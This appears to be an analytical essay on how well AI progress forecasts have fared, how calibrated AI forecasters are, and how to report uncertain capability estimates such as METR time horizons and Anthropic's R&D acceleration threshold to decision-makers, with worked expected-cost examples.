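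Most of the more recent forecasts that have resolved predicted slower progress than occurred. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study of biological risk, experts expected AI to take years to reach a virology threshold that it had apparently already reached. LEAP has produced several similar misses, although its members don't answer carelessly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

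One LEAP question concerned LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts probably expected this score about five years too late.

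In April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts the 3-hour mark as passed in April. The method behind 80% horizons is disputed, but the forecasts were about the figure METR would publish, so they were wrong regardless of that dispute.

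Todd compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with what had happened by October 2026:

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most LEAP forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
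| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The last and largest miss concerns the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them about 28 years before the researchers' median date. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

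This record makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they are, because errors that underestimate progress show up sooner than errors that overestimate it. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. Similarly, if someone forecasts that a threshold will be crossed in 2030, the error is clear immediately if the crossing happens in 2026, but only after 2030 if it happens in 2040. This bias can't explain misses as large as those on mathematics and programming, but a fair record should use forecasts for a fixed date and count them only after that date has passed.

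One such record, for 2025, is much better. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast, between November 2024 and January 2025, where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found mixed results when people forecast which of OpenAI's risk levels its systems would reach, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know than benchmark scores are.

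The forecasts tested here looked only about a year ahead, and the respondents were unusually bullish. Their median date for AI systems that are better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey at about the same time gave 2042 for a similar threshold. Epoch AI's analysis gives little support for the idea that the group with the better short-term record is also right about the long term. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, since people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what those scores will lead to.

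Few questions have resolved so far, and the outcomes are correlated. In Todd's own LEAP forecasts, for example, three of the five outcomes fell inside his ranges. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside 26% of the time.

When outcomes are correlated, even a long list of misses is hard to interpret. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities. If the outcomes are independent, she has only about a 0.3% chance of missing ten or more. But benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons all rise faster when AI progress as a whole speeds up. In the extreme case where a single cause makes all 20 ranges hit or miss together, she has a 20% chance of missing all of them. Todd blames many of his early misses on one shared cause, which was that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He therefore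 often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasters whose predicted dates have been too late several times might want to move all their dates earlier, and some already have. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. Past misses justify some correction, but they mostly share one cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen.

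### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and their calibration is easier to measure because they can answer thousands of questions. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 systems for 90% prediction intervals on 1,000 numerical questions, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The systems could search news articles from January to August 2025, and the answers came from articles published between September 2025 and January 2026.

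No system's intervals reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move these figures by only one or two points. Most systems had more than 80% coverage when the answer was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% when it was above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a system searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because the systems searched more on harder questions.

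Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated the interval score, using logarithms so that questions with answers in the millions wouldn't outweigh questions about percentages. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a better score, because its intervals were more tightly focused on plausible values. Claude Sonnet 4.5's intervals were wide but still missed the answer 32% of the time.

Some of the questions barely required forecasting. One published example asks how much climate finance developed nations agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure governments had settled in November 2024. If easy questions like this are common, coverage on real forecasts may be even lower than the results suggest.

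A later study found much better calibration. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI systems the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to predict the results, which came out after the systems' training data ended. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The systems' 80% intervals contained the measured result about 80% of the time, and they were wider for effects that proved harder to predict. On the newest papers, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, compared with 0.082 for simply predicting the average effect from the other papers.

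The difference between the two studies doesn't necessarily mean that AI systems have become calibrated. Vivalt tested mostly newer systems, but the task was also different. Most of the effects were small, so a system could rule out extreme values in advance, whereas the answers in QuantSightBench ranged from fractions to very large numbers. Vivalt also told the systems to allow for sampling variation. In addition, results from the same paper tend to be similar. If each of the 36 papers counted as a single result, an observed coverage of 80% would be compatible with a true coverage of about 67% to 93%.

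The results of comparisons between AI systems and human forecasters have changed quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored AI systems in each of four quarterly contests up to mid-2025, though their lead in late 2024 was small enough to be due to chance. It also warns that studies testing AI systems on questions whose answers are already known may be unreliable, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. By November 2026, Vivalt was citing newer work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems forecast geopolitical events better than people did.

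Users of an AI forecaster can correct for known overconfidence. If its 90% intervals have contained the true value 75% of the time, they can treat the next one as a 75% interval, or widen it by the amount that would have made past intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. This correction relies on the next question resembling the old ones. Few questions about when AI will cross a new capability threshold have been resolved, and the forecaster's errors on these questions may all share a cause.

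## Reporting an uncertain estimate to people who must act on it

A well-calibrated range can still leave its reader unsure what to do. Suppose a company has promised to add stronger security to any AI system with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours or more. The best estimate for its newest system is 20 hours, but the 95% credible interval runs from 8 to 50 hours, which includes the threshold. Whether the company should add the security now depends on how likely the true horizon is to be at least 40 hours, and on how bad it would be to add the security unnecessarily or to leave it out when it was needed.

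### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

If the posterior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is ln(50/20)/1.96, or about 0.47. The threshold is ln(40/20) ≈ 0.69 above the best estimate, or 1.48 standard deviations. The chance that the system is over the threshold is the share of the bell curve beyond that point, about 7%.

Now suppose that adding the security to a system that doesn't need it wastes $10 million, mostly through delay. Failing to add it to a system that does need it costs an extra $190 million on average, mostly because someone may steal the system. If *p* is the chance that the system is over the threshold, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × $10 million and the expected cost of waiting is *p* × $190 million. Acting is cheaper when

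If acting too early would cause a loss of 10 units and acting too late a loss of 190, acting now has the lower expected loss when the probability *p* that action is needed exceeds 10/(10 + 190) = 5%.

The company should therefore add the security, even though the system is probably below the threshold, because adding it has an expected cost of $9.3 million, compared with $13.1 million for waiting. A further test that immediately settled whether the system is above the threshold would be worth at most $9.3 million, the expected cost of the company's best choice without the test.

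The same rule shows how large a safety margin should be. With a test this noisy and a 5% cutoff, the company should act once the best estimate reaches 18.5 hours. If acting too late were a thousand times as bad as acting too early, the cutoff would be 0.1% and the company should act once the estimate reaches 9.4 hours. A test with half the uncertainty on the logarithmic scale would let the company wait until the estimate reaches 27 hours at the 5% cutoff, so better measurement has direct commercial value.

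The 7% applies only to the system the company has tested. If time horizons double every four months and the security takes four months to install, the company will probably have a system with a time horizon near 40 hours by the time the security is ready. That system would have about an even chance of being over the threshold, which is a much stronger reason to start work.

### Six ways to report the same result

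| Form of report | In this case | What a reader can decide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval | 8 to 50 hours | A crossing is possible, but its probability is unclear |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | Below 43 hours | Whether to act, if a late mistake costs 19 times as much as an early one |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | At least 9 hours | Whether the system has almost certainly passed some lower threshold |
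| Full distribution | 19% chance of more than 30 hours, 7% of more than 40, 1% of more than 60 | Whether to act, for any threshold and any costs |
| Separate results for each statistical model | 7% chance of more than 40 hours with one curve, 27% with another | Whether the decision depends on the choice of curve |
| Verbal scale | "Very unlikely" to be over 40 hours | Very little, unless the words have fixed meanings |

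Using a confidence level as a trigger implies an unstated judgement about how much worse it is to act too late than too early. Acting whenever the top of a two-sided 95% interval is over the threshold means acting once there is a 2.5% probability that the true value is over it, which makes sense if acting too late is 39 times as bad as acting too early. Using a one-sided 90% bound, which is 36 hours here, implies a ratio of nine. Two officials following different customary rules could therefore see the same test results and one would act while the other would not, without their having discussed how bad each mistake would be.

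The full distribution avoids this because readers can apply their own cutoffs. It still depends on the statistical model, so it is also useful to report results for each model separately. In the table, the second curve fits the data as well as the first but has a best estimate of 30 hours, with the same relative uncertainty. A company with a 5% cutoff would act under either curve. A company with a 10% cutoff would wait under the first and act under the second. If it averaged the two, it should act if it gave the second more than about 15% of the weight.

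Trivedi and Nord argue more generally that a statement of uncertainty must fit its use. Someone predicting when a battery will fail needs an uncertainty estimate that helps manage the risk, while someone estimating the gravitational constant needs one that supports scientific inference.

### What METR meant by "at least 16 hours"

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did too well on METR's tasks for METR to measure its time horizon precisely. METR chose to report it as "at least" 16 hours and, according to The Decoder, gives no precise estimates above that figure.

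Declining to give a precise figure was sensible, but "at least 16 hours" is easy to misread. "At least" usually introduces a lower bound, whereas METR's 95% interval for Mythos started at 8.5 hours. Sixteen hours was the point beyond which METR considered its measurements unreliable. A regulator with a 12-hour threshold could take the phrase as proof that Mythos had crossed it, even though the interval includes values below 12 hours. It would have been clearer to write that the best estimate was above 16 hours, where the test is unreliable, and that the 95% interval started at 8.5 hours.

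Critics also faulted the presentation of METR's chart. Lee points out that readers had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to learn that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Others objected that the chart cut off the top of the error bar, which hid how long and lopsided it was and left out the part that matters most for a safety decision. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20, which may be a more useful description than the interval.

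Thomas Kwa of METR says the most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and its extrapolation, not the exact horizon of any one system. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including failed attempts, changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

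METR's chart is much more useful to someone planning for the next few years than to someone deciding whether one system has passed a threshold set in hours. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons with diagnostic plots that help show whether the measure is valid. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

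### A best estimate just below the threshold

Anthropic faced a real version of the invented case in 2026. One threshold in its policy concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if it observes capabilities improving at twice their earlier rate, or expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Twice the rate means as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two.

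In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before that it was under the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

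METR was right about the wording, because "less than two" accurately describes 1.97 but makes a very close result sound like a pass. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July systems was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. Both can be true because a company can cross an early warning threshold before the risk is high.

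METR published its own estimate of the acceleration in November, and Brinsa describes three ranges that came with it:

| Range for the rate of progress, relative to the earlier rate | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.8, around an estimate of 1.9 | Error in each system's score, at 95% confidence |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed |
| About 1.3 to 3 | The METR team's overall judgement, with no stated confidence level |

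All three ranges include the threshold of 2. If a reader treats the first as a credible interval whose upper part is half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a 40% chance of being above 2. At that probability, waiting would make sense only if acting too early did at least two thirds as much harm as acting too late. The first range also doesn't account for the choice of which systems to include. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

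Other figures from the same period were easy to confuse with this one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal system rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But the company's policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, mentions an estimate of "at least" 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document published with the system, but that is a lower bound, so it can't show that the true figure is under 2.

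In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving her own view. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, a judgment it based on the systems it expected in the future. Yet its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, put that system below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

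Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the statements in the system card and the filing can both be true, because the card is about one system and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Anthropic's policy covers both observed and expected acceleration. A reader who saw only one of the documents could easily be misled, so a company that reports on a threshold should say whether it is describing a tested system or making a forecast.

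Some of the uncertainty in this case can't appear in any interval. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement.

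### Thresholds that a developer cannot rule out

Developers' safety frameworks deal with this uncertainty in several ways, usually without numbers. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company release a system with its standard protections if the system's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is a safety margin of unstated size. In May 2025 the company applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not yet rule out that the system needed them.

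The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. The current version instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty counts against release, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the standard alone.

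The standard also doesn't include a probability. In the hypothetical case, the company is 93% sure that its system is below the threshold. Many people would call that a strong argument, but the company should still act. Anthropic acknowledges that people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

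OpenAI has treated uncertainty as a reason for caution. For example, it slowed training before concluding that Astra met the Critical threshold. Earlier, in July 2025, it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* builds the margin into its tests with "alert thresholds", which a system should reach before the critical capability level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. In the invented case, an alert threshold of 18.5 hours would serve the same purpose for the 40-hour limit.

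Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm. They may express the result as a risk score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for the limits of the assessment. The chapter's examples of such limits include tests that fail to bring out a system's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Past accuracy is a reason for a larger margin, since most forecasts have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

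Signatories must also estimate when they will have a system beyond the highest risk tier they have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The chapter doesn't set the size of the safety margin. A developer could calculate one as above, from the error of its tests and how harmful each of the two mistakes would be, but the code doesn't require this.

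### Words for probabilities

Many risk reports use words instead of numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). From these words alone, readers can tell that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

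The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines its likelihood terms as probability ranges. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The panel also gives a separate confidence rating, unrelated to confidence intervals, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality, amount and consistency of the evidence.

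It would help to report the probability of an AI risk separately from the strength of the evidence behind it. A 7% chance based on a few experts' guesses is more likely to change than a 7% chance based on hundreds of relevant tests, and readers can't tell from a single rating such as "low" which kind of estimate they have.

Defining probability phrases doesn't guarantee that people will interpret them as defined. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's phrases on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as too low and "very unlikely" as too high. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought people's readings closer to the official definitions.

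Even when readers know the definitions, the categories are too broad for some decisions. Both 7% and 1% are "very unlikely", but a company with a 5% cutoff should act on the first and not the second.

### Whether ranges reduce trust or excuse inaction

Officials and scientists sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. The experiments used topics such as unemployment and migration. People who saw a numerical range recognised that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal statements that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more.

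This is good evidence against hiding a range from the public, but weaker evidence about AI, because the participants were judging published facts and had no decision to make. A minister who trusts a range may still ignore it. This can easily happen. In its coverage of METR's assessment, The Indian Express gave the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but under the heading "Pace of progress has doubled".

A more serious objection is that a wide interval gives people an excuse to do nothing, because they can say the evidence is unclear. But if acting too late is the more expensive mistake, poor data on a system that looks safe usually strengthen the case for acting. Suppose the best estimate in the invented case is still 20 hours, but the interval widens to about 3 to 142 hours. The chance of being over the threshold rises from 7% to 24%, and the expected cost of waiting rises from $13 million to $46 million.

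False precision can also be costly. A company that reads only "20 hours" and treats it as exact will wait, which costs $3.8 million more on average than acting. If a late mistake would cost $1.9 billion, the expected cost of waiting rises to $131 million, while acting still costs $9.3 million.

The objection is stronger when the cutoff is very low. A company that acts as soon as the estimated probability reaches 0.1% will be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. Acting is still justified each time if the company has correctly estimated the harm from acting and from not acting, but people may stop responding after so many false alarms. Whoever sets such a cutoff should say in advance how many to expect.

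The cutoff also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for a delay, while most of the harm from a dangerous system may fall on other people. If the company in the example would bear only a tenth of the $190 million, its own cutoff would be 10/(10 + 19), or about 34%, and it would wait. A cutoff that protects the public must therefore include other people's losses. Someone other than the developer should set it, preferably before the test results arrive.

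### One estimate, reported in full

A report on the invented system could read as follows:

> In October 2026 the evaluator tested System A, which the company plans to release in November, and estimated its 50% time horizon on self-contained software tasks that a program can grade. The best estimate is 20 hours, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 8 and 50 hours and a 7% probability that it is above the 40-hour threshold. These figures come from a logistic curve fitted to six attempts at each of 200 tasks, allowing for similarities between related tasks. The prior treats every doubling of the horizon between one minute and 2,000 hours as equally likely. Only nine tasks take people more than 24 hours, and none takes more than 50, so the top of the range depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A second curve that fits equally well gives a best estimate of 30 hours and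 a 27% probability of being above the threshold. The range does not allow for errors in the human times, and if people need twice as long as assumed, the best estimate is 40 hours. The range also leaves out any improvement from better tools, and it does not apply to work that a program cannot grade. The company says it did not train the system on the public tasks, which make up 15% of the test, but the evaluator has not been able to check this. Before the test, the regulator judged that adding security too late would be 19 times as bad as adding it unnecessarily, and so set the cutoff at 5%. The probability is above 5% with either curve, so the company will add the security before release. This estimate applies only to System A with the tools it had in October, and the evaluator will test the next system before the company starts using it internally.
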